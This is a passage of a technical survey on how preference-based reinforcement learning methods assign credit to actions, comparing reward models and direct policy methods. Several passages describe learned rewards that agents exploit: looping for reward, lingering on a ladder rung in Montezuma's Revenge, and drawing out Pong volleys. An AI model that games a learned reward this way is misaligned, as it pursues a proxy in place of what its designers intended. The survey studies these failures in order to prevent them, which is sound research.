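*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) shows that if people answer by shortfall but the learner assumes partial return, the "reward" the learner fits is an estimate of the best policy's advantage, $Q^*(x,a) - V^*(x)$. This mistake helps with credit assignment. Fetching a cloth, for example, gets its full credit at the moment of fetching, because the judge has already worked out what the cloth is for. If the estimate is exact, maximising its sum gives the same best policies as the true reward. In simulations, an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm learned faster from the estimated advantages than from the true rewards. This may partly explain why methods that assume partial return have worked so well with human answers.

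But the estimate is never exact. As in the maze, a constant error can change which policy is best when episodes can end early. If the estimates are all slightly too high, the robot can collect reward forever by wandering in a loop. If they are all too low, any way of ending the episode looks better than a long detour.

Knox and colleagues checked how much this matters in 1,080 runs on small grids with simulated judges. They compared a learner that maximised the sum of the estimates with one that took the highest-scoring action in each state, a choice that a constant error doesn't affect. The two performed differently in only 75 runs. In 73 of these, they had correctly predicted the better learner from whether the best loop's total was positive or negative. Padding the training segments with zero-reward steps after the end of an episode reduced the error but did not remove it. Contrastive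 Preference Learning avoids the problem by training a policy directly on the assumption that people answer by shortfall.

The mistake is much more dangerous if people compare behaviour by the value of the end state. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) proves that when every comparison is between two single steps from the same state, a learner that assumes partial return learns the value function, plus a constant, as its reward. The robot then receives reward for every step it spends close to the goal.

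The example has three states. The robot waits in an ordinary state until it gets a chance to move on, passes through an intermediate state with a reward of −1, reaches a goal with a reward of $M$, and returns to the start. If $M$ is 20 and the chance of moving on is 1% per step, a full cycle takes 102 steps on average and earns 19, or about 0.19 per step. If the learned reward is right except in the intermediate state, where it is +1 instead of −1, the cycle appears to earn about 0.21 per step and staying in the intermediate state appears to earn 1, so the robot stays there. Its true reward is then −1 per step, the worst possible result, although the error in the learned reward is only a tenth of the goal's reward.

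Marklund and colleagues point to a similar failure in the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, where an agent trained on a learned reward climbed a ladder on the way to a key and stayed on the top rung. This failure can occur only when the agent can't revisit the goal often and can linger at a halfway point.

In the first case, the shortfall protects the learner by subtracting the starting value. A robot that stays beside the goal starts and ends with the same value, so it gains nothing by staying. The people in the delivery experiment subtracted only about half of the starting value. By a rough calculation from their average weights, a three-step segment spent standing still would get credit for $0.94 - 0.53 = 0.41$ of the state's value. Human answers may well push a learner somewhat towards lingering, although nobody seems to have measured this directly and the weights come from a single task.

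A learner can also fail by assuming the regret preference model when people actually answer by partial return. Suppose that in a good state staying gives a reward of −0.01 and leaving gives 0, but leaving leads to a bad state where every step gives −1. Someone who answers by partial return will slightly favour single-step clips of leaving. A learner that assumes the regret model infers that leaving is better in the long run, and so it leaves the good state.

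Marklund and Van Roy worked out which combinations recover a reward that matches what the person wants, given unlimited answers:

| How people answer | Learner assumes partial return | Learner assumes regret preference model | Learner assumes end-state value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | Yes | No | Yes |
| Shortfall, with correct beliefs about the task | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Shortfall, with mistaken beliefs | No | No | No |
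| End-state value | No | No | Yes |

The end-state model is the safest assumption here because the learner fits the judge's $V$ separately and then discards it. If people ignore the future, the fitted $V$ is zero everywhere. If they are wrong about the future, the error goes into $V$ and doesn't affect the learned reward. For example, suppose someone wrongly thinks that a robot leaving the left edge of a grid reappears on the right, next to the treasure. They may then prefer clips in which the robot heads left. A learner that uses the grid's true dynamics and assumes the regret preference model will wrongly infer a reward on the left.

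This safety requires more data. In Marklund and Van Roy's simulation on a 5×5 grid, reducing the typical error in the rewards to a tenth of their range took about 15,000 comparisons. Learning was faster when both segments ended in the same state, because the end values then cancel. That is hard to arrange outside a simulator, for the same reasons that it is hard to start two rollouts from the same state.

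Judging decisions has one advantage over judging outcomes. Even a judge of outcomes who never errs reveals only their order, as in the example from Wang and colleagues, and the order isn't enough to determine whether a gamble is worth taking. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* compares a safe action worth 0 with a gamble that has even chances of losing 10 or winning a prize. If the prize is 11, a judge who goes by shortfall prefers a clip of the gamble to the safe clip, whether the gamble wins or loses. If the prize is 9, the judge prefers the safe clip. The judge has then done the planning for the learner, which only helps if the judge can plan. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2026) instead measures the shortfall as the best result that was possible before the action, minus what the action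 leads to if the policy that produced it continues. It cites psychological evidence that people judge decisions by imagining futures and alternatives.

Researchers can also avoid choosing among the three models by comparing full trajectories. If two trajectories start in the same state and run to the end, and transitions are deterministic, all three models give the same odds. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) compares full trajectories partly because simulated answers based on the partial return of short segments don't match human ones. Comparing full trajectories leaves all the credit assignment to the learner.

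### Exoskeletons and spinal stimulation

A few studies have let dueling bandit methods learn from people directly, in problems where the goal is the person's comfort or recovery. An exoskeleton is a motorised frame that moves its wearer's legs, and nobody has a formula for a comfortable gait. In a 2020 study by Tucker, Novoseller and colleagues, three able-bodied people walked in one, said which of two gaits they preferred, and could also suggest a change such as a longer step. The algorithm assumed that similar gaits have similar hidden scores, so it could also learn from each answer about gaits the wearer hadn't tried. After 20 trials of different step lengths, it had settled on similar but distinct gaits for the three people. In a second study that year, an algorithm tuned six gait settings for six able-bodied people by searching along one line through the space of settings at a time.

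Sui, Yue and Burdick used a related method in 2017, in a clinical trial of electrical stimulation for people with spinal cord injuries. There are too many stimulation settings to try each one, so their algorithm used correlations between settings to learn about many of them from each comparison.

These trials are small and provide little evidence about credit assignment. The algorithm chose each gait or stimulation pattern as a single arm before the walking or treatment began. The exoskeleton took many steps in each trial, but its own controller handled them, and the learner only had to find a few good settings.

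## Simulated control experiments with a learned reward model

To study learners that choose every step themselves, researchers mostly use simulated robots and video games that already have a reward function. They hide the reward from the learner. When the learner asks which of two segments is better, a program picks the one with the larger total true reward. The researchers then score the final policy with the true reward. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) gives two reasons for using games with a known reward: the scores are objective, and experiments with computed comparisons run faster.

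### What a simulated judge can show

These experiments show whether an algorithm can recover a known goal from a limited number of comparisons. They provide less evidence about how it would work with people, because the program that stands in for a person judges clips by partial return, which is how most of these algorithms assume people judge. Kim, Park and colleagues (2023) found in *Preference Transformer* that people and programs often disagreed about the same pairs of clips. In one pair, the program preferred the clip in which a four-legged robot was closer to its goal, although the robot had flipped over, and the human judge preferred the other clip.

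A high final score also doesn't prove that the learned model rewarded the right steps. A policy can score well with misplaced rewards if the task can be solved without accurate ones, and poor exploration can lead to a low score even when the rewards are perfect. Researchers who know the true reward can compare it with the learned reward at each step, but the experiments below mostly do this for a few example segments.

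A simulation can reveal the goal without any comparisons. If an episode ends whenever the robot falls over, the learner can infer that falling matters. Christiano and colleagues therefore removed all variable-length episodes and replaced early endings with a penalty, which the learner had to infer in most tasks. In the Atari games, they also covered the score display with a black rectangle.

### Learning a reward from short clips

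Most later work follows the design that Christiano and colleagues introduced. Three processes run at the same time:

1. The policy acts in the environment, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm updates it to maximise the total predicted reward.
2. The method cuts pairs of segments from the resulting trajectories and sends some of them to the judge.
3. A neural network that predicts a reward for each step trains on all the answers so far.

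The network predicts a reward for every step in both segments, and the Bradley–Terry formula converts the two totals into the probability that the judge prefers one segment over the other. Training adjusts the network to make the judge's actual answers more probable, so nobody has to label individual steps. Because the fitted reward applies to single steps, the policy can be trained on it like any other reward.

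To choose which pairs to have labeled, the method trains three networks on different random samples of the preference labels. It draws ten times as many candidate pairs as it needs and selects those for which the networks' predictions differ most.

In the same year, Wirth and colleagues wrote that they knew of no algorithm that could handle comparisons between trajectories with different starting states, which these clips generally had. Christiano and colleagues left part of the problem to the judges, asking them to pick the clip in which "better things happen" and to consider only events they saw. For the Atari games, they added that it didn't matter how the player had got into its situation. These instructions probably pushed the judges towards partial return, much like the reworded question that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested later.

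On eight simulated robot tasks, agents trained with 700 comparisons computed from the true reward nearly matched agents trained on that reward directly with an ordinary algorithm. With 1,400 comparisons, training on the learned reward worked slightly better than training on the true one. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the learned reward gave credit to behaviour that usually comes before a high reward, which makes learning easier. On most tasks, human comparisons were between half as efficient and equally as efficient as computed ones. They were clearly better for a four-legged robot, where people were instructed to prefer a robot standing upright. Each human result comes from a single run, and one of the researchers supplied the comparisons for two of the tasks.

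The seven Atari games were harder. With 3,300 computed comparisons, the method matched or came close to ordinary reinforcement learning on BeamRider and Pong, but never on Space Invaders or Breakout. With 5,500 human comparisons per game, the results were often similar to those from 40% fewer computed comparisons. In Qbert, the agent trained on human feedback never learned to pass the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. In the racing game Enduro, the agent trained on human feedback did better than ordinary reinforcement learning. Random exploration rarely gets past another car, but people rewarded any progress towards passing one.

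The judges saw only about 0.6% of the 50 million steps in an Atari run, since their 5,500 comparisons of two 25-step clips covered 275,000 steps. The method also worked where no reward function existed. A one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which the researchers made in less than an hour.

Christiano and colleagues then removed parts of the method one at a time, using computed comparisons. Three of the results bear on credit assignment:

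- When all the comparisons came from the start of training, the learned reward captured only part of the goal. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so the volleys went on and on.
- Clips taught the robots more than single steps did, and longer clips helped more per clip but less per frame.
- When the network trained on the true total reward of each segment instead of comparisons, the robots also did much worse. The totals vary widely in size, which makes them hard to predict.

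Choosing questions by disagreement was less successful, and on some tasks it did worse than choosing at random.

### Reusing experience and testing imperfect judges

An untrained robot mostly twitches, so early clips look alike and a judge's answers provide little information. *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) therefore begins with a period of exploration without a judge. The learner receives an artificial reward for reaching states far from those it has already visited, so its behaviour is varied by the time the questions start.

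PEBBLE also reuses old experience. Christiano and colleagues had used algorithms that learn only from fresh experience, because stored rewards go out of date as the reward model changes. PEBBLE recalculates the reward of every stored step whenever the reward model is updated, so the policy can keep learning from old steps. Lee and colleagues report that PEBBLE outperformed earlier preference-based methods on walking and manipulation tasks. Neither change affects credit assignment, since PEBBLE still fits step rewards to comparisons of their sums.

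Both groups had tested their methods with simulated judges that never made mistakes. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) is a benchmark of two walking tasks and two manipulation tasks, with a choice of simulated judges. Besides the perfect judge, one follows the Bradley–Terry model and one gives the wrong answer 10% of the time. Others skip pairs in which both clips are poor, or declare a tie when the clips' total rewards are close. A short-sighted judge gives each step 10% less weight than the next, so a step 20 steps before the last has 12% of the last step's weight.

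PEBBLE beat an updated version of the method of Christiano and colleagues on most of these tasks, with the largest gains in manipulation. Both methods used the initial exploration and chose their questions by disagreement, so the gap must come mainly from the learning algorithm and its reuse of experience. Both did fairly well with judges who were always correct, but often did poorly with the two who gave wrong answers. On the harder walking task, a judge who declared ties or skipped pairs was more useful than a perfect judge who always chose.

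Every simulated judge in B-Pref adds up the true step rewards, sometimes with extra weight on the last steps. The benchmark therefore doesn't test what happens when people judge decisions or end states, as the studies of human judges suggest they partly do.

### Rewards that fit every comparison

The summed reward leaves credit assignment unresolved. Suppose a robot opens a drawer by grasping the handle and then pulling, and the two steps always appear together in the clips. Rewards of 0.1 for grasping and 0.9 for pulling add up to 1, as do rewards of 0.9 and 0.1. Both fit every comparison equally well, and we can't tell which is right by collecting more clips of the same kind.

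How the model divides the reward between grasping and pulling doesn't affect the total as long as the robot always does both, as in the doorway example of Jia and colleagues. It matters once the policy can do one without the other. Suppose pulling is really worth 0.9 and grasping 0.1, but the model has them reversed. A robot that grasps and releases the handle five times then collects 4.5 in learned reward, while opening the drawer earns only 1. A learner that keeps asking the judge questions can show the judge this new behaviour and correct the mistake, but a learner with a fixed dataset cannot.

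A large dataset also leaves much undetermined. 500 comparisons of 64-step segments cover 64,000 steps but provide only 500 answers. Where those answers don't settle the rewards, the network gives similar steps similar rewards, and its training also favours some solutions over others. For example, if the rewards for grasping and pulling were two separate numbers that both started at zero, standard training would raise them equally, to 0.5 each.

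Gao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found this kind of even spread in practice. In a task where a robot puts a lid on a box, the standard model's rewards were almost flat across a segment, while the true rewards varied widely. Gao and colleagues explain that training stops pushing two segments apart once the preferred one has the higher total, though the push actually fades gradually. In a 100-step segment, an average lead of 0.03 per step gives a total lead of 3. The model then assigns 95% probability to the correct preference, and the push is about a tenth as strong as at the start.

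### Weighting steps by attention

Kim and colleagues argue that people judge a clip mainly by a few striking moments. Their Preference Transformer uses the type of neural network behind most language models. For each step, it predicts a reward $\hat r_t$ that can depend on everything earlier in the segment. An attention layer then looks at the whole segment and gives each step a weight $w_t$, with the weights adding up to 1. The segment's score is

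$$\sum_t w_t \hat r_t,$$

which goes into the Bradley–Terry formula as usual.

When the policy trains, however, it receives $\hat r_t$ without the weight. If a step has a weight close to zero, its reward hardly affects the segment's score, so the comparisons barely constrain that reward, yet the policy receives it in full. The weights add another ambiguity, because a weight of 0.5 and a reward of 0.4 contribute as much to the score as a weight of 0.25 and a reward of 0.8.

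Kim and colleagues tested the model on fixed datasets, using 100 to 1,000 comparisons of 100-step segments per dataset. They supplied the human preference labels themselves. The table shows average results for three groups of tasks. Scores in the first two groups are scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and an expert gets 100. Scores in the third are the percentage of successful attempts.

| Tasks and judge | True reward | Reward from the current step only | Reward from history, equal weights | Preference Transformer |
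|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze, people | 59 | 20 | 24 | 49 |
| Maze, program | 59 | 26 | 39 | 50 |
| Walking and hopping, people | 84 | 62 | 71 | 84 |
| Walking and hopping, program | 84 | 80 | 86 | 80 |
| Manipulation, people | 79 | 73 | 69 | 75 |
| Manipulation, program | 79 | 77 | 73 | 78 |

With human answers, the Preference Transformer had the best average among the learned rewards in every group, with a large lead in the maze. With computed answers, it scored below the simpler history model on walking and hopping. On those tasks, the current-step model scored 62 with human answers and 80 with computed ones, which shows how much simulated answers can overstate a method's performance.

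The results don't show that the weights caused the improvement. The model with equal weights is an older kind of network, so the comparison changes both the architecture and the weighting. Kim and colleagues did not test the same transformer with equal weights. Their most direct evidence for the weights is a pair of plots in which the weights spike when the robot turns towards the goal or flips over. They also used 300 comparisons to teach a one-legged robot to do a double backflip, which it failed to learn with a reward based on the current step alone. That result supports the use of history, since the robot's current position doesn't show how many times it has turned, but it isn't evidence about the weights.

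Some of the datasets are also poor tests of a reward. Gao and colleagues cite evidence that policies can score highly on these maze and walking datasets even with incorrect rewards. On one walking dataset, policies trained with each of the three learned rewards scored between 108 and 110, about the same as with the true reward. The large differences in the maze are more informative.

Other groups later got mixed results with the Preference Transformer. Gao and colleagues tested it on eight manipulation tasks, where it succeeded less often on average than the standard reward model. Taranovic, Celik and colleagues (*PAWS*, 2026) found it the strongest of the existing methods they tested on ten manipulation tasks.

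### Weighting steps by resemblance to an expert

Gao and colleagues take the weights from an expert demonstration instead of inferring them from the comparisons. Their method, Search-Based Preference Weighting, finds the closest match in the demonstration for each step of a segment and measures the distance $d_t$ between the two. The weight of the step is

$$w_t = \frac{\exp(-d_t/\tau)}{\sum_k \exp(-d_k/\tau)},$$

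where $\tau$ controls how strongly the weights favour close matches. With $\tau = 0.7$, the best setting in their tests, three steps at distances 0, 1 and 2 get weights of about 77%, 18% and 4%. The method multiplies each step's predicted reward by its weight, adds up the results and fits the comparisons as before.

Even with a weight of 0.2 for grasping and 0.8 for pulling, many pairs of rewards give the same weighted total, so the ambiguity remains. But training now changes the reward for pulling four times as fast as the reward for grasping, so pulling tends to end up with most of the credit. All the extra information comes from the demonstration.

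This assumes that the steps resembling the expert's decided the comparison, which is plausible when a segment wins because the robot did something right, but less so when it loses because of a mistake. The weights add up to 1 in every segment, so if a robot reaches for an object perfectly and then drops it, most of the blame goes to the reaching. Winning segments that contain the same movement can offset this, but only if the data include enough of them.

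Gao and colleagues used one demonstration and 100 or 200 comparisons for each of eight tasks. They ran the same policy algorithm on every learned reward, with five runs each. These are the average success rates over the eight tasks with 200 comparisons:

| Method | Use of the demonstration | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reward model | None | 42% |
| Preference Transformer | None | 39% |
| LiRE, which learns from ranked lists of segments | None | 56% |
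| Standard reward model with a pre-trained policy | The policy first imitates the expert | 41% |
| Standard reward model with pre-trained rewards | The reward first measures similarity to the expert | 31% |
| D-REX | Extra comparisons in which the expert wins | 45% |
| Search-Based Preference Weighting | Weights for the steps | 69% |

The comparison with the standard model isolates the effect of the weighting fairly well, because the two methods are identical when all the weights are equal. But the weighted version also uses a demonstration, which could help for reasons unrelated to credit assignment. That explanation is less likely because none of the other methods that use the demonstration gained much from it. Shuffling the weights within each segment would be a stricter test, because it would show whether it matters which steps receive which weights.

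Gao and colleagues also compared the learned rewards with the true ones. In a task where the robot unplugs a peg, the overall distribution of learned rewards was much closer to the true distribution with the weights than without them. This is weak evidence on its own, since a model could produce the right mix of high and low rewards but assign them to the wrong steps. Plots of segments from two other tasks are better evidence, because they show the weighted model's rewards rising and falling with the true rewards.

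The method kept its advantage on the two tasks tested with human judges. With 200 human comparisons, it put the lid on the box in 56% of attempts, against 19% for the Preference Transformer. On a task of sweeping an object into a hole, the success rates were 70% and 39%.

### Updating the policy on whole segments

Taranovic and colleagues avoid using step rewards altogether. They argue that the trouble comes from fitting a model to the totals of segments and then asking it about single steps, which it was never trained to score separately. Their method, PAWS, fits an advantage function $A$ to the comparisons by adding up its values over each segment. It then trains the policy to imitate the actions in the data and gives every action in segment $\sigma$ the same weight,

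$$\exp\left(\frac{A(\sigma)}{\lambda}\right),$$

where $A(\sigma)$ is the segment's total and $\lambda$ controls how strongly the policy favours the best segments. In the drawer example with $\lambda = 1$, grasping and pulling both get a weight of $e^1 \approx 2.7$, however the model divides the total between them. If the policy used the step values instead, the weights would be 2.5 and 1.1, and an arbitrary choice by the model would decide which action got which.

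The designer chooses what fraction of the data should effectively count, rather than setting $\lambda$ directly. Taranovic and colleagues used 10% for manipulation, so about 100 of the 1,000 segments in 500 comparisons dominate the update.

In their central test, they train one advantage function and use it in both ways. The table shows average success rates over ten manipulation tasks for two types of network. The second column gives the result of imitating all the data equally.

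| Comparisons | Plain imitation | Simple network, step weights | Simple network, segment weights | Transformer, step weights | Transformer, segment weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 46% | 40% | 51% | 44% | 52% |
| 500 | 57% | 67% | 78% | 63% | 78% |

This test isolates the effect of the step estimates better than any test of the Preference Transformer, because the data, the comparisons and the type of network stay the same. With 50 comparisons, weighting by step was worse than ignoring the comparisons. In another test, Taranovic and colleagues trained the transformer on 64-step segments and then shortened the segments for the policy update. Success fell steadily from 78% at 64 steps to 64% at 8 steps, which was close to the result for single steps.

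PAWS's lead over other methods is smaller. With 500 comparisons, the Preference Transformer succeeded 73.5% of the time on the same tasks, and with 50 it came within two percentage points of PAWS. Taranovic and colleagues also had ten people outside their team each make 50 comparisons for each of two tasks. On the door-opening task, the better version of PAWS succeeded 86% of the time and the Preference Transformer 77%. On the button-pressing task, the difference was well within the margin of error.

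PAWS gives every action in a good segment the same credit, so it mostly avoids the credit assignment problem instead of solving it. Suppose the data contain only RRL and RLR from the three-step example, and the model has learned to score RRL 0.3 higher than RLR. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the policy imitates the actions of RRL about 20 times as strongly as those of RLR, including the wrong action at step 3. Adding RRR to the data would fix this, because the segment with the highest total would then be right at every step. PAWS therefore needs some segments that are good throughout, whereas accurate step rewards would let a learner combine the good parts of different segments.

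The tests suited this approach because Taranovic and colleagues collected the data from four policies of different skill, so a segment from a skilled policy tended to be good from beginning to end. They consider this more realistic than creating imperfect data by adding random noise to an expert's actions, as some earlier work did. They expect that weighting single actions would probably work better with such noise, where good and bad actions alternate within a segment.

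## Simulated control experiments without a reward model

PAWS doesn't rely on its values for single steps, but it still fits them before it trains the policy. A learner can instead skip this model and fit the policy directly to the comparisons. The policy then can't exploit mistakes in a learned reward, because there isn't one. The methods below differ greatly in how they use the comparisons to determine which actions become more likely.

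### Using the policy's own probabilities as scores

Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, assume that judges follow the regret preference model. An action's shortfall is its advantage under the best policy with the sign reversed, so a segment's score is the sum of its advantages $A^*(s,a)$. They combine this with a result from maximum entropy reinforcement learning, in which the learner earns its reward plus a bonus for acting unpredictably. If $\alpha$ sets the size of the bonus, the best policy satisfies

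$$\pi^*(a \mid s) = e^{A^*(s,a)/\alpha}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad A^*(s,a) = \alpha \log \pi^*(a \mid s).$$

The advantages in the Bradley–Terry formula can therefore be replaced with log-probabilities. If $\sigma^+$ is the preferred segment and $\sigma^-$ the other one, the loss for one comparison is

$$-\log \frac{1}{1+\exp\left(-\alpha\left[\sum_{\sigma^+}\log\pi(a\mid s) - \sum_{\sigma^-}\log\pi(a\mid s)\right]\right)}.$$

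(The full version gives later steps less weight.) Training adjusts $\pi$ to minimize this loss over all the comparisons. The policy replaces the reward model, and there is no reinforcement learning stage afterwards. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a common method for training language models, is the special case in which both segments are one step long and start in the same state.

The three-step example shows how the method assigns credit to actions. Suppose $\alpha = 1$ and the policy's choice depends only on the step number. Comparisons of RRL with RLR determine only that the log-odds of choosing R are 0.3 higher at step 2 than at step 3. A policy that starts with even odds moves equally towards R at step 2 and L at step 3, so it makes the same mistake as the crude rule. Adding comparisons of RRR with RLR sets the log-odds of R at step 2 to 0.7, so the log-odds at step 3 must be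 0.4. The policy then chooses R 67% of the time at step 2 and 60% at step 3, and a smaller $\alpha$ would raise both percentages. The method therefore needs varied comparisons as much as a reward model does.

Hejna and colleagues' method avoids the constant errors that Knox and colleagues found in learned rewards, because raising every action's log-probability by the same amount would make the probabilities add up to more than 1. Hejna and colleagues prove that the method finds the best policy for the maximum entropy problem if it has unlimited answers from judges who follow the regret preference model.

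With limited data, many policies fit the comparisons equally well, and some favour actions absent from the data. Lowering both segments' summed log-probabilities by the same amount leaves the loss unchanged, so the loss doesn't keep the policy close to the recorded behaviour. Hejna and colleagues fix this by multiplying the losing segment's sum by a number between 0 and 1, so that raising both sums equally reduces the loss.

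The experiments tested Contrastive Preference Learning on six robot manipulation tasks, using recordings of policies that succeeded about half the time. The main baseline fitted a reward to the same comparisons and then trained a policy with a strong algorithm for fixed datasets. With 10,000 comparisons of 64-step segments, Contrastive Preference Learning succeeded 68% of the time on average and the baseline 63%. With comparisons of every pair among 2,500 segments, about 3.1 million in all, the averages were 67% and 56%. With camera images as input, the gap shrank to 3 points or less, but Contrastive Preference Learning still ran 1.6 times as fast and used less than a quarter as many parameters.

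The preferences in these tests came from a program that estimated advantages from an expert policy, so they fit the method's assumptions. Results with human answers were less consistent. When trained on the walking and hopping comparisons that Kim and colleagues had collected, Contrastive Preference Learning scored 109 on one hopping dataset, where the Preference Transformer scored 87. On one walking dataset it scored only 48, against 77. Hejna and colleagues suspect that those answers don't follow the regret preference model, because one person gave them all following rules planned in advance. They also had to train an extra model to predict preferences between whole segments, because 100 to 500 answers per dataset were too few to use directly.

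### Nudging the whole policy

Zhang and Ying (2024), in *Zeroth-Order Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference*, give credit to a change in the policy instead of to any action. The policy is a function with $d$ adjustable parameters $\theta$. Each update has four steps:

1. Pick a random direction $v$ and make a slightly different policy with parameters $\theta + \mu v$, where $\mu$ is a small distance.
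2. Run both policies for $N$ episodes each and pair up the trajectories.
3. Ask $M$ judges about each pair, and convert the share who prefer the new policy's trajectory into a score difference by inverting the Bradley–Terry formula.
4. Average these differences to estimate how much better the new policy is, and move $\theta$ along $v$ in proportion to $d/\mu$ times that average. A negative average moves it the other way.

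The order of steps 3 and 4 matters when outcomes are random. The risky policy from Xu and colleagues returned 1 in 10% of episodes and 0 otherwise, while the safe one always returned 0.01. If scores equal returns, 72.9% of judges prefer a successful risky episode to a safe one, and 49.75% prefer a failed one. These shares correspond to score differences, risky minus safe, of 0.99 and −0.01. Their average over all episodes is 0.09, which equals the difference in expected return. The method can therefore optimize expected return where a simple count of wins would not, but only if judges disagree often enough to reveal the size of each difference.

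It is also very expensive. Zhang and Ying prove that the number of answers needed is of order

$$\frac{d^8H^3}{\varepsilon^5},$$

ignoring a logarithm. This gets the learner to a point where the squared slope of the expected return is at most $\varepsilon$, which may not be near the best policy. With 100 parameters, 20 steps and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the formula gives about $8\times10^{24}$ answers. Much of this cost comes from testing one random direction at a time. A tiny $\mu$ would make the method worse, because dividing by $\mu$ magnifies the errors in the estimated differences.

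Zhang and Ying used a million simulated answers per update, from 1,000 judges on each of 1,000 pairs. They tested their method on a 5×5 grid where the environment reverses each move with probability 0.4. The final policy earned 1.94 per episode, against 1.80 for a policy trained on a learned reward, but the uncertainty ranges overlap. The lead was larger when the judges followed a different curve from Bradley–Terry, but Zhang and Ying's method was given the correct curve and the reward model wasn't.

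DPO ended at −4.13. Its formula attributes a trajectory's whole return to the chosen actions, which is wrong when some of the return comes from luck. DPO was also confined to policies close to a poor starting policy. A version of DPO that kept collecting new comparisons reached 1.71.

In *Fusing Rewards and Preferences in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues re-implemented the perturbation method on the same kind of grid because the original code wasn't available. They could not tune it to match the results of their own method, which uses log-probabilities as scores, much as Contrastive Preference Learning does.

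### Segments that start in different places

Zhang and Ying later joined Assmus and colleagues on SP3O, which uses short segments and ordinary gradients. Their judge follows an end-state value model and forecasts how the current policy will continue. The learner cuts its trajectories into segments of length $L$, pairs them at random, and has the judge compare each pair many times to estimate the score difference $D$. The first update then moves the policy in the direction

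$$D\sum_{k=1}^{L}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_k\mid s_k),$$

where the sum covers the actions of one segment. These actions become more likely if the segment won and less likely if it lost. Later updates on the same data correct for how much the policy has already changed, and a limit on this correction keeps the policy from moving too far.

The segments don't need to start in the same state, although a better starting position raises $D$. If a robot starts beside the goal, its segment will probably win whatever the robot does. All the actions it might have taken there get the same extra credit, and because their probabilities add up to 1, this credit cancels on average. Different starting states therefore add noise but no bias. Assmus and colleagues prove that the average update from segments points in the same direction as the update from whole trajectories if the current policy produced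 the segments and the forecasts are accurate.

The best segment length depends on how good those forecasts are. If the judge watches $N$ steps per update and its forecasts are off by at most $\nu$, the error in the policy's estimated value is, with probability $1-\delta$, at most

$$\frac{\sqrt{(L/N)\,\ln(2/\delta)}}{1-\gamma} + \nu\,\gamma^{L-1},$$

where each step counts for a fraction $\gamma$ of the one before. Longer segments mean fewer comparisons, which raises the first term, but the forecast then covers a later and less important part of the return. Take $\gamma = 0.99$, $N = 90{,}000$ and $\delta = 0.05$. Going from 5 to 50 steps raises the first term from 1.4 to 4.5 and cuts the second from $0.96\nu$ to $0.61\nu$. Longer segments are then better only if forecasts can be off by more than about 9, on a scale where returns go up to 100.

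The experiments used three simulated bodies (Ant, HalfCheetah and Swimmer), with 100 runs for each setting. With the longest episodes, SP3O beat the online version of DPO, the perturbation method and P3O, an earlier method that compares whole trajectories, for at least one of three segment lengths. Its advantage generally grew with episode length. In a separate test on HalfCheetah, the best segment length increased with the number of steps the judge could watch, as the bound predicts. SP3O also reduced toxic output from a language model about as well as P3O did, and faster when the model wrote longer texts.

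These tests favoured SP3O. The simulated judge's forecast was the reward that the robot later collected, so the judge's answers reflected behaviour outside the segment. Assmus and colleagues kept the total number of steps shown to the judge the same across segment lengths, so shorter segments required many more answers. With 1,000-step episodes and 50 answers per pair, a training run requires about 225,000 answers for whole trajectories and 4.5 million for 50-step segments. The tests also did not compare SP3O with a method that uses a learned reward.

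### Comparing what happens next

Yu, in a draft from November 2026, compares trajectories separately for each action. Eight trajectories start from the same state and then develop separately. For each time step, the judge compares every pair of trajectories still running at that step, based on what happened from then until the end. A win counts as +1, a loss as −1 and a tie as 0, and each action taken at that step is scored by its trajectory's average result.

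Here is the calculation for four trajectories from the three-step example, with a judge who makes no mistakes:

| Trajectory | Reward from step 2 on | Credit at step 2 | Reward from step 3 on | Credit at step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RRR | 1.4 | +1.00 | 0.5 | +0.67 |
| RRL | 1.0 | +0.33 | 0.1 | −0.67 |
| RLR | 0.7 | −0.33 | 0.5 | +0.67 |
| RLL | 0.3 | −1.00 | 0.1 | −0.67 |

RRL gets positive credit for its good choice at step 2 and negative credit for its bad choice at step 3. A comparison of whole trajectories would have given all three of its actions +0.33. The later comparisons exclude what happened earlier, so a good start doesn't offset the bad choice at step 3.

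By the middle of an episode, however, the trajectories are in different states, and one may win only because it was already in a better position. Yu therefore trains a critic on the same comparisons to predict the winner from the two states alone, and subtracts its prediction from the result. If the critic predicts that a trajectory has an 80% chance of winning, the expected result is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. The action is then credited with only 1 − 0.6 = +0.4 for a win, and −1 − 0.6 = −1.6 for a loss. The critic must be trained on earlier batches of data so that its prediction can't depend on the action being evaluated. Subtracting the prediction then reduces noise without changing the average update.

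### What the update optimises

The main theorem gives the average update $g$ without the critic. Let $G_t$ be the total reward from time $t$ to the end, $T$ the length of the trajectory, and $K$ the number of trajectories in the group. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[g] = K\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t<T} w_t\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\Big], \qquad w_t = c_t\,u_t(G_t).$$

Here $u_t(G_t)$ is the chance that $G_t$ beats the result of another trajectory still running at time $t$, minus the chance that it loses. The factor $c_t$ is the chance that at least one other trajectory in the group is still running. In a group of eight, if each trajectory has a 10% chance of lasting until time $t$, $c_t$ is 52%. Late steps that few trajectories reach therefore get less weight.

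The standard update for learning from rewards uses $G_t$, usually minus a baseline, while this one uses $c_t u_t(G_t)$. If the result that follows an action beats 80% of the others and loses to 20%, the action gets 0.6 before weighting, regardless of the margins.

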